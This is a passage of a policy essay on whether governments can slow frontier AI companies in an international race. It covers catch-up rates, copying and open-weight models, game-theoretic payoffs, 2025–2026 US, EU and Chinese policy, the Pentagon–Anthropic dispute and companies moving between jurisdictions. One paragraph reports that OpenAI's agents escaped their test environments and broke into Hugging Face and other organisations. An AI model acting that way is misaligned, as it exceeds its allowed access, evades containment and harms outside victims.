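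A follower moving at 53% of the leader's speed falls almost half a month further behind every month. At that rate, Chinese companies would have lost about ten months over the roughly 21 months from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro. But by Raschka's measure, their lag at release fell from 130 days to 64. Perhaps the American advantage in compute is newer or less useful than Parrack's figures imply. Copying probably explains much of the difference, though, and a company that keeps up by copying can't easily overtake the company it copies.

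If Parrack's figures are right, American companies could also slow down a good deal before a homegrown competitor gained on them. At 60% of full speed, they would still pull away from it. At 40%, they would lose a three-month lead in about two years. If they stopped completely, they would lose it in a little under six months. Copying could shorten these times, because followers can keep learning from models the leader has already released.

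A government that plans to slow its companies therefore has good reason to first make them harder to copy. It can order them to guard their model weights and check who is buying access. Among the ways of deriving capability from American models, tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it is fixable and probably has a large effect. American delays would no longer hold back a follower cut off from American models, but the follower would have to progress at its own speed.

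Parrack also warns about espionage, since a rival that steals a company's model weights or algorithmic secrets could erase much or all of its lead overnight. Pacing would give companies time to improve their security. It might also slow them down less than it seems to, because rushing causes delays too. Parrack counts failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release that set OpenAI back weeks to months.

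The compute advantage might not last either. China could pool its companies' chips in one project, which would cancel the American company's edge if the project had 3.5 times as much compute as China's leading company has now. The advantage also depends partly on American export controls on chips. Anthropic, which has an interest in staying ahead, says the main task for the United States and its allies is to avoid squandering their lead in compute.

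### Open-weight models

Rules on companies have little effect on models that people can run themselves. The developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. As UK AISI points out, the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these options once the weights are public, and users can often remove any remaining safeguards. They can also copy the model to private systems that nobody monitors.

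Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the United States, and much of this use is hard to track, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and another committee (2026). American companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best closed ones, and no American open-weight model competes at the same price. The report also concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

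A speed limit on American companies would make Chinese models more attractive, because the quality gap would narrow while the price gap remained. In UK AISI's tests, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek's model did worse. Customers who switched would shift revenue from companies that obeyed the rule to companies outside it.

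Open-weight models also give other American companies a shortcut. A startup could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and begin its research three months behind the frontier. Improving a finished model takes much less compute than training one from scratch, so a law that applies only above a certain amount of compute might not cover the startup, even though it is in the United States.

The government could forbid American companies to use Chinese models, but the House chairmen's report predicts that removing them would be slow and expensive. It compares the models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to pay to replace it. A company can switch AI models more easily than it can replace a cell tower,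 but an inspector would have more trouble finding a banned model, because a copy is just a set of files.

The chairmen also believe that China gives models away as a strategy to make other countries dependent on them. They may be right, but an American rule would face the same difficulty if Chinese companies only wanted customers, or if the models were American. The government can stop Amazon from publishing a model's weights, but it can't get them back once they are public.

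### Dangers abroad and dangers at home

Some dangers don't depend on where a model is built. If a Chinese company lost control of a powerful AI, Americans could suffer as much as anyone, and a rule on American companies would not prevent it. Such a rule also would not keep a dangerous foreign open-weight model from a criminal in Ohio. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or hazardous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

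A one-sided slowdown would also make it harder to defend against cyberattacks. The months between the release of a closed American model and an open-weight model of similar skill give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good tool without safeguards. UK AISI found that this gap had already narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, defenders will have even less time. A rule could avoid some of this by slowing the development of new models without delaying defenders' access to existing ones.

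Other dangers start inside American companies, and a national rule can reduce them whatever China does. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Parrack lists several other intrusions, including one into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and says OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations about its agents' behavior. More testing and tighter controls at OpenAI would have made these accidents less likely. The victims were in several countries, so an American rule would have protected foreigners too.

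As long as American companies lead, a national rule also covers the most dangerous models, because those are the most capable. It gives safety researchers more time before those models improve again. And if American companies postpone building a model they can't yet protect, spies can't steal it in the meantime.

### Most of the race may be at home

Defenders of national regulation can fairly reply that most frontier companies are under one government. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States. These companies are rarely more than a few months apart in capability, so an American company that slows down alone usually has to worry about another American company first.

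Gan's model, in which a head start takes some of each rival's chance at the prize, gives a rough idea of how much a national rule could reduce the incentive to race. If three American companies and one Chinese company were evenly matched, two-thirds of what an American company gained by getting ahead would come from its two American rivals. A rule that held all three American companies to the same speed would remove that part of the incentive. In practice, the share would probably be higher at first, because the Chinese company starts out behind.

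Gul also describes a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies, each strong enough to change the economics of AI. Some put more pressure on American companies than others, since a model a year behind the frontier doesn't threaten anyone's chance at the prize. But with so many companies, it is more likely that at least one will stay close, so a setback at Moonshot would do little to reduce the pressure.

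As the United States' lead shrinks, more of the pressure on its companies comes from abroad, and a fixed speed limit becomes harder to keep. Congress could instead tie the limit to the lead, loosening it automatically if the lead fell below, say, two months. Officials would then need a measure of the lead that everybody accepted, and an error of a few months would matter a great deal. If the lead were eight months, the United States could delay for six and still be two months ahead, but if it were three, the country could delay for only one.

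## Will a government that is itself competing restrain its own companies?

Hobbes's sovereign can settle a quarrel between two subjects because it makes no difference to him which of them wins. A government in an international AI race has a stake in how fast its companies move, because their speed is part of its own strength. In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that no king can be rich, glorious or secure if his subjects are too poor or too weak to keep up a war against their enemies. He meant this as a point in favor of monarchy, since it gives the king a reason to care how his subjects are doing. The same dependence gives a government in an AI race a reason not to slow down its companies.

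### The same game between governments

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to regulate their AI companies strictly enough to slow them down. The numbers measure how well each government thinks its country does.

| | China regulates | China doesn't regulate |
|---|---|---|
| **US regulates** | US gets 3, China gets 3 | US gets 0, China gets 4 |
| **US doesn't regulate** | US gets 4, China gets 0 | US gets 1, China gets 1 |

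The two governments face the same payoffs as the two racing companies did, so each gets one point more by not regulating, whatever the other does. As a result, neither regulates and both get 1.

A fine solved the problem for the companies because a government could impose it, but nobody can fine the United States or China. So a government can have enough power to restrain its companies and still choose not to.

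The payoffs in the table are for a government that cares only about how its own companies do against foreign ones. Most governments would also count an accident at home as a loss. Let *h* be the expected loss, in the same points, from the domestic accidents that regulation would prevent. The payoff for not regulating falls to 4 − *h* if the other country regulates and 1 − *h* if it doesn't, so regulating is better whenever *h* is above 1, whatever the other government does. With *h* = 1.5, the United States gets 3 by regulating and 2.5 by not regulating if China regulates, and 0 or −0.5 respectively if China doesn't. Both governments therefore regulate without needing a treaty or trust.

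A government deciding whether to regulate can compare the benefit of racing with the expected loss, which is the chance of an accident times the damage. If racing is worth $100 billion a year to a country and brings a 2% yearly chance of a major accident, the accident would have to cost more than $5 trillion for the government to prefer regulation. If the chance is 20%, an accident costing more than $500 billion would be enough. Two governments with identical interests may therefore choose differently because their advisers disagree about the odds.

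Danger from foreign AI doesn't give a government more reason to slow down its own companies, although it does give the government more reason to want an agreement. If an accident in China would also hurt Americans, the United States is worse off when China doesn't regulate. But it suffers that loss whether or not it regulates its own companies, so the loss doesn't affect which choice is better for it.

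### Abiri's case against trading safety for speed

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticizes the reasoning that leads both governments to the table's bottom right corner. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race, because each month of speed does more for its security than oversight would. He thinks this belief depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow companies enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more to a country's safety than the haste takes away.

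Abiri argues that a lead wouldn't last because Chinese companies catch up within months. If so, a country that drops its safety rules accepts lasting risks in exchange for a brief advantage. Falling behind would also be brief, so the gap between 4 and 0 in the table looks too wide. However, the leader might pull away for good if its short lead came just as AI began to automate AI research.

Abiri disputes the assumption that rules slow companies down, citing cases from other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before Congress reformed the process in 1992, and about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. Companies that tested financial products under a British regulator's supervision got to market 40% faster than others. He concedes that bad rules do harm. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more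 than $50 billion a year, with small banks bearing a disproportionate share.

Some of this evidence is less relevant than it looks. Abiri presents a survey about digital assets as early data on AI rules. In it, 57% of institutional investors said that regulatory clarity was the main thing that would make the digital asset market grow. He also cites a model of AI regulation in five jurisdictions, in which strict rules are best for consumers when foreign competition is strong. A government that is racing may have a different goal.

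The bigger problem is that a rule that ended the race among companies would have to slow them down, however well it was administered. Abiri is persuasive about testing, audits and incident reports, but these need not delay a company much.

Abiri's argument about security is stronger. He expects unregulated AI to make cyberattacks and propaganda easier in the near term. Later it could help small groups build biological weapons, and eventually it could produce systems that nobody controls. These losses belong in *h*, and racing makes them worse in a way the table leaves out, because capabilities spread within months and soon reach the country's enemies.

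By January 2025, China had had binding rules on AI for 17 months, and its regulators had once kept Baidu's chatbot from the general public for nearly half a year. That month David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that President Biden's order on AI had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" Sacks was wrong about regulation in general, though he could fairly have said that China set no limit on how fast its companies developed AI. Chinese regulators had also softened the 2023 rules before adopting them, dropping a blanket licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy but keeping the controls on content.

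The delay to Baidu's chatbot is evidence that a competing government will sometimes slow its own companies. The Chinese government imposed the delay because it fears uncontrolled speech at home, and for that kind of harm its *h* is above 1. Neither it nor any other government with frontier companies has yet treated the loss of control over an AI system the same way.

### Why falling behind might be worse

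Many officials think losing the race is the greater danger. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, a page on the administration's AI website, says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that year that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

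A serious argument against restraint is that a country can recover from most accidents but might not recover from a rival's dominance. A rival with much stronger AI might break into its military networks, outproduce it and dictate terms without fighting. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued decades ago that a greatly stronger side need not fight to get what it wants. A 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied similar reasoning to AI and predicted that an early leader's advantages would compound. A leader can also use part of its lead to work on safety and press its standards on others, while a careful country in second place can do neither. And no government can be sure that a foreign one is really restraining its companies, so an honest country may be the only one that slows down.

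Some people who are very worried about AI have made similar arguments. As Abiri recounts, Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security within two or three years, and that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

The game can represent this fear by lowering the payoff for regulating alone, say from 0 to −10. If its rival doesn't regulate, a government now compares −10 with 1 − *h*, so it prefers to regulate only when *h* is above 11. If its rival does regulate, it still compares 3 with 4 − *h*, so it regulates when *h* is above 1. With *h* = 5, the United States would regulate only if China did. Regulating would give it 3 rather than −1 if China regulated, but −10 rather than −4 if China didn't.

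Between 1 and 11, then, each government does best by copying the other, as in the Stag Hunt. The more catastrophic defeat would be, the more reason a government has not to slow down alone. But the fear of falling behind doesn't justify refusing to slow down together if each government can check that the other is doing so.

Another weakness of the plan to win first and regulate afterward is that nobody has said what would count as winning. A government whose companies are a few months ahead has to keep racing to stay ahead, so next year it would have the same reason to postpone regulation as it has now, and the models would be more dangerous.

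### Why governments err toward too little

In Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman observes that states are "more wary of overregulating than underregulating AI". At the time, the EU's AI Act was still a draft, and most governments had gone no further than nudges and voluntary principles. They worried that strict rules would drive innovation to other countries. Chesterman thinks this worry is rational for a small country, which will mostly have to live with rules that larger ones make.

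He also draws on a dilemma that David Collingridge described about half a century ago. Governments could easily control a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know enough about its harm to justify slowing it down. By the time they do, control has become slow and expensive. Politics probably also discourages early control, because the press will report it if a minister drives a company's laboratory abroad, but she will get no credit for an accident she prevented.

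Chesterman calls it a tragedy that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. The governments of 2026 fit this description rather well. The European Union has the most detailed AI law but few frontier companies, while the United States has most of the frontier companies but no federal AI law. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports the complaint that European policymakers over-regulate without having "skin in the game". Two of the four conditions for national regulation, reach and will, tend not to occur together, because the companies that give a government reach also give it something to lose.

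China's government has shown that it is willing to hurt its own largest technology companies, but it may have done so partly to make them race better. Between 2020 and 2023, as Just Security recounts, its crackdown wiped trillions of dollars off their share values and broke Alibaba into six. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that the government also used this campaign to push the companies toward core technologies, including AI.

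### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

President Trump replaced Biden's order in January 2025 with one that aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His AI Action Plan followed in July. In November he launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up government-backed science, and in December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Each measure either helped the companies move faster or removed something that might slow them.

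An order of June 2, 2026 went the other way, asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a sharp change of direction. But companies don't have to take part, and the government got no authority to block a release, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026). The previews also give national security agencies early access to the models that are best at cyberattacks, which is useful to a government that is competing as well as to one worried about the risks.

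That September, Vance said the companies were "begging the government to regulate them", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on September 29 he instead praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. The same day, Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI and presented the White House Accord, which six companies had signed and which he called "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In effect, the companies had asked for a rule, and the government, which was competing with another country, left them to work it out among themselves.

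Accidents do seem to have had some influence. Basu describes the Accord as the government's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and the Accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". In the game's terms, officials have probably raised their estimate of *h*, but only enough to produce previews and promises.

The European Union has been loosening its regulation too, though it started with much stricter rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule. Chatham House attributes the EU's turn toward "competitiveness" to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth.

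France and Germany had already lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for foundation models, the large models on which other AI products run. Both were worried about competitiveness, and each had a promising AI company, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. So even a small stake in the race seems to weaken a government's willingness to regulate. The British government promised an AI law and then concentrated on attracting American investment.

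China's leaders have both promoted and controlled AI. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping told officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and to prepare for "unprecedented risks and challenges". That August, the government published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the whole economy, and in September a rule requiring labels on AI-generated content took effect. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for both support for AI research and better monitoring of AI's risks in a single article. None of these measures limits the pace of development.

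### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The American government's dispute with Anthropic suggests that it has the means to coerce an AI company, which makes its inaction hard to attribute to weakness rather than lack of will. Anthropic had sold Claude to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, under contracts that ruled out two uses. Anthropic's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) names them as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human.

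In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk". On March 6, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Amodei wrote that no American company had received that label before.

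The removal order came ten days after the meeting. Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), which is far more than almost any fine under an AI law.

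Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck it down under one of them, and found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November Morse (2026) thought it probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

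The department had a serious argument. Elected governments, not companies, decide how to fight wars, as Amodei accepts, and a model that refused an order during an operation could get people killed. Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behavior every time it trains a new version, and that the military can't stay on an old version forever. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

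In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label, Bot Mutiny reports. OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. A company deciding whether to restrict the use of its models can see that it may lose a large customer by doing so, and that a rival is ready to step in.

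The dispute was about how the military may use Claude, not how fast Anthropic may develop it, so it doesn't prove that the government wants its companies to race. But the strongest pressure the government has put on an AI company so far was to remove a safeguard. According to Amodei, officials also threatened before the deadline to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Biden had used the same law to make companies report large training runs.

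A later president could again reverse how these powers are used. On the appeals court's reading, a Secretary needs no evidence of bad motives to exclude a product, so one who worried about reckless development might exclude a company whose models were poorly controlled. That would give a company that depended on military contracts a strong incentive to control its models better. But it wouldn't limit how fast companies develop AI, because the label covers only what the government and its contractors use. Anthropic said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the vast majority of its customers were unaffected, and a company in that position could go on developing its next model as fast as it liked.

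## Can companies escape regulation by moving?

Governments hold back from regulating AI partly because, as Simon Chesterman observed, they worry that innovation will move to other countries. But moving lets a company escape only the rules that depend on where it puts its headquarters or facilities, such as data centers. A market-access rule applies to whatever a company sells in a territory, so a company that moves must still follow the rule to sell to customers there.

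Suppose complying with a rule costs a company $300 million a year, and moving away would cost the equivalent of $200 million a year. Moving saves the company $100 million a year if the rule applies to companies with headquarters in the state. But if the rule applies to models sold in the state, a company that moves spends the $200 million and is still covered, so it must either comply or stop selling there. Stopping makes sense only if the company earns less than $300 million a year from the state's customers.

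In August 2024, OpenAI warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. The law firm Cooley explains that the EU AI Act similarly applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market or whose AI produces output used in the EU.

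### Delaware and California

Jurisdiction shopping is choosing where to incorporate, build, train or sell in order to come under laxer rules. Scholars disagree about how it affects the rules themselves, and the two best-known predictions are the Delaware effect and the California effect.

An American company can incorporate in Delaware without having an office there, and Delaware collects fees from every company that does so. William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that this had produced a "race for the bottom". Managers choose the state, so a state that wants the fees writes laws that suit managers at the expense of shareholders, and other states have to follow or lose the business. Companies had once favored New Jersey, but after it tightened its laws in 1913 under Governor Woodrow Wilson, they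 went to Delaware instead.

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that competition could improve the law. Investors pay less for shares in a company whose home state lets managers cheat shareholders, so managers who need to raise money have a reason to choose a state with good law. The evidence is mixed. Robert Daines (2001) found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian (2004) found this only among smaller companies and only until 1996.

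Whoever is right about shareholders, Winter's reply doesn't help much with AI safety. It works because a bad law hurts the same people whose money the company wants. Bystanders who might die in an AI catastrophe have no shares to mark down, so a company that picks a state with reckless laws doesn't have to pay more to raise money.

David Vogel made the opposite prediction in *Trading Up* (1995). Federal law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and California was too large a market for carmakers to abandon. German carmakers that already built clean cars for Americans then had less reason to oppose strict standards in Europe. Vogel called this upward pull the California effect. Anu Bradford described a larger version, the Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide because that is easier than running two systems. They may then lobby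 other governments to adopt the rules because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, the money they have spent on compliance keeps competitors out.

Cary and Vogel can both be right because they studied different kinds of rules. A company can choose which state's corporate law applies to it by filing paperwork there, but the exhaust limits a carmaker must meet depend on where drivers live.

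### Why a slower pace doesn't spread

The Brussels effect requires more than a large market. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examined whether the EU AI Act, then a draft, would change products sold outside Europe. A company first decides whether the EU market is worth the cost of complying. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant version everywhere or keep a separate version for the rest of the world.

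Suppose a company would have to spend $100 million a year to maintain a second version of its product for sale outside Europe, while selling the European version everywhere would cost it $40 million in extra work and lost sales. The company will sell only the European version. But if that version is so much worse that selling it elsewhere would lose $500 million in sales, the company will maintain both.

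Much depends on how early in development the two versions have to split. A rule that requires different training data may force a company to train a second model, which is expensive, whereas complying by changing a setting costs almost nothing. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of Tesla, which used a software update to reduce what its Autopilot could do in Europe but not elsewhere. They expected the Act's requirements to spread for some products, such as medical devices, but less for those already tailored to one region, such as credit scoring.

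The release date may be the easiest thing for a company to vary between markets. It can sell the same model in America in March and in Europe in September without building anything twice. So if Europe required a safety test during training, models sold elsewhere might well go through it too, but a required delay in release would mostly affect Europeans.

Evidence from the Act's first years is thin. Euronews (2026) reported on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, in which 47% of those that cited the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. A company can cite a law without changing its products, though, and the analysis itself described the effect as "not yet broad-based". Some American companies have gone the other way and changed only the services they offer Europeans, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*

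A company that can't escape a large market's rules by moving may still escape them if its own government bargains them away. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that relief from American steel and aluminum tariffs would depend on further changes to their digital rules.

### Cotton mills and oil tankers

Child labor in the United States shows what happens when rules depend on where goods are made. In 1900, about a quarter of the workers in Southern cotton mills were under 16. Northern states had stricter laws, and mill owners there complained of losing business to the South. A state could forbid child labor in its own factories, but it couldn't shut out cloth that children had made in another state, because the Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states.

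In 1916, Congress banned interstate trade in goods from factories that employed children under 14. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1918, by five votes to four. The majority held that Congress could not use trade rules to offset the advantage a state gained from laxer labor laws. Congress then tried a tax, which the Court also rejected, and a constitutional amendment, which too few states ratified. A lasting federal rule came only with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which, like the 1916 law, kept goods made by children out of interstate trade. The Court upheld it in 1941.

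The share of US children aged 10 to 15 who worked fell from about 18% in 1900 to about 5% in 1930, before there was a lasting federal rule. States had their own restrictions, and by 1918 North Carolina barred children under 12 from factories, but state laws may not deserve much of the credit. Carolyn Moehling (1999) found that minimum-age laws had little effect between 1880 and 1910, so rising incomes and new machinery probably did more. Competition between states didn't prevent progress, but it left a gap that took Congress 22 years to close, and a race among AI companies could be over in far less time.

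Shipowners could escape regulation even more easily than mill owners. The country where a ship is registered sets most of the rules on board, and an owner can register a ship in a country it never visits. After the Second World War, many owners chose Panama or Liberia, which had low fees and few inspectors. In 1978, the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tons of oil.

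Fourteen European countries responded in 1982 with the Paris Memorandum, an agreement to inspect foreign ships that called at their ports and detain the dangerous ones, wherever they were registered. Each country first promised to inspect a quarter of visiting foreign ships. Since 2011, member countries have aimed to inspect every ship, and to inspect risky ones more often.

In 2000, inspectors detained 1,764 ships, or 9.5% of those they inspected. In 2019, they detained 526, or about 3%, even though by then they were targeting the riskiest ships. The rate has since risen to about 4%. Newer ships and stricter international standards explain some of the improvement, but owners also have a strong reason to make repairs before an inspection, because a detained ship earns nothing.

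Shipowners still shop around for registries. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage. But registries now have a reason to care about their ships' condition, because inspectors pay more attention to ships from countries with bad records. Inspectors can't check ships that stay away, though, and many old tankers carrying Russian and Iranian oil avoid European ports altogether. These are probably the ships most in need of inspection.

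Factories, unlike ships, are expensive to move, and research on pollution suggests that they seldom move to escape rules. In *The Effect of FDI on Environmental Emissions*, Demena and Afesorgbor (2020) combined 1,006 estimates from 65 studies of how foreign investment affects emissions in the host country. If companies were sending their dirtiest work to countries with lax rules, foreign investment should raise emissions there. The average effect was close to zero, and after adjustments for differences among the studies, foreign investment seemed to reduce emissions. Abiri cites a 2017 review that also found that environmental rules have little effect on competitiveness.

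But pollution rules usually add only a few percent to a factory's costs, while a strict limit on the speed of AI development could take away a company's chance of winning the race. That would give the company a much stronger reason to move.

### What an AI company can move

A company can change its place of incorporation in a few months with lawyers and a shareholder vote. Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. The following March, Delaware changed its law in favor of controlling shareholders, much as Cary would have predicted. But a safety law need not depend on where a company is incorporated. Since 2004, for example, American tax law has treated a company that reincorporates abroad as American if its old shareholders still own at least 80% of it.

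Researchers are harder to move. They have families, mortgages and visas, and those in San Francisco can change employers without moving. A company that ordered its staff to another country would lose some of its best people to the rivals that stayed. This constraint may weaken as AI does more of the research, because a company that needs 50 people can move more easily than one that needs 5,000.

A finished data center stays where it is, but a company can build the next one wherever there is land, electricity and a willing government. A data center that uses a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs something like $50 billion, including its chips. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners, including the Emirati company G42, announced a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. That November, Musk's xAI and the Saudi company Humain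 announced a 500-megawatt project in Saudi Arabia.

The Gulf offers American AI companies energy, money and quick permits, and they had no federal limit on AI development to escape. They are expanding abroad rather than leaving the United States, and they need American export licenses for the chips. Still, a company with a large data center in Abu Dhabi could train its models there if the federal government ever restricted training in the United States.

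Once that data center exists, moving the work is easy. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 4 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes just under an hour. Training data can take longer, but a company can copy it in advance. A company without foreign capacity has to rent or build some. xAI's first data center in Memphis took about four months, which was famously quick.

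A company that moves can't take its customers with it. If it leaves a market, it loses the revenue, and a rival will collect some of that money and spend it on its own research. A country's power over a company therefore depends heavily on the size of its market, and a small country has little hope of making a frontier company do anything it strongly dislikes.

### Threats, delays and moves

AI companies have threatened to leave more often than they have left.

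| Date | What the company said or did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI's Sam Altman said it might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act | He said two days later that it had no plans to leave, and it stayed |
| July 2023 | Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to people in the US and Britain but not the EU | It opened Claude to the EU in May 2024 |
| June 2024 | Apple withheld its AI features from the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act | They reached European iPhones by April 2025 |
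| July 2024 | Meta said it would not offer its next multimodal Llama models in the EU | The licenses for Llama 3.2's image models and Llama 4 excluded EU users |
| August 2024 | OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California | Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September, and OpenAI stayed |
| December 2024 | OpenAI launched its video generator Sora without the EU | It opened Sora to the EU in February 2025 |
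| July 2025 | Manus, a Chinese startup, moved its office to Singapore | China blocked its sale to Meta in April 2026 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed leaving California if the state blocked its restructuring | The state let it go ahead in October, and OpenAI promised to stay |

Manus is the only company here that changed countries. Most of the products withheld from Europe arrived within a year. Several of these delays had more to do with privacy or competition law than with the AI Act, and none of the delays is known to have slowed a company's research.

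A company's threat to leave can influence politicians who believe it, even if it is empty. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he had at least considered what the state could lose. A year later, he signed SB 53, a milder law that also applies to companies based elsewhere. No frontier company is known to have left California because of it.

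The threats are weak evidence of how companies would respond to a strict speed limit, because no government has imposed one. OpenAI's executives could reasonably accept a reporting duty that costs a few million dollars but leave over a rule that costs billions.

### How China got Manus back

Manus makes AI agents, which carry out tasks such as research with little human input. It began in Beijing and moved its office to Singapore in July 2025. According to *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026), it may have moved mainly because of American rules. The United States largely bars its investors from funding Chinese AI, and a Singaporean company might have found it easier to buy advanced Nvidia chips. In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for a reported $2 billion and that Manus would close its operations in China.

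China's government did not accept that Manus had become Singaporean. On January 8, 2026, its commerce ministry said that officials would check whether the sale complied with laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March, officials called the two founders to Beijing for meetings and stopped them from leaving the country, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters. On April 27, China's top planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement and told everyone involved to withdraw.

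By then, Manus's staff had joined Meta's AI team and its investors had reportedly received their money, so it wasn't clear how anyone could reverse the sale. Meta still reversed it, and from the beginning of June it barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, Manus announced that it would operate independently again and delete data that certain users had generated since December 29, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026).

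In October, fifteen months after Manus left Beijing, its parent company raised more than $500 million from investors including the Chinese internet company Tencent. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars, adds that the company had been considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which would help it list its shares in Hong Kong.

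China could do this because Manus still had close ties to the country. Its founders came when officials summoned them, and some of its investors were Chinese. Meta also had revenue at risk, since advertisers in China brought it about $18 billion in 2024. Two better-known companies had already tried moving to Singapore. Gordon points out that TikTok still faced an American ban after setting up its international headquarters there, and that Shein, the clothing company, still hadn't managed to list its shares in New York.

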